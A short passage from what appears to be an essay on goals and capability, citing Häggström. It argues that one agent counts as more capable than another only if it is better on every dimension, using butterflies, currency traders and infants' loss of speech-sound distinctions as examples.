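One agent is more capable than another, in the sense used here, only if it is at least as good on every dimension. (Häggström uses a similar standard for intelligence.) Humans aren't more capable than butterflies in this sense, because butterflies can taste with their feet and humans can't. The retention claim therefore doesn't apply to them, and there is no reason to expect either one's goals to include all of the other's. The same is true of the traders who think in dollars and yuan.

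Even growing up may not count as becoming more capable by this standard. At six months, a baby in an English-speaking family can usually hear the difference between two Hindi consonants that sound identical to her parents. By about her first birthday, she will probably have lost this ability. Her parents can do almost everything else better than she can, but if she preferred one of the two sounds, they couldn't share that preference without help.
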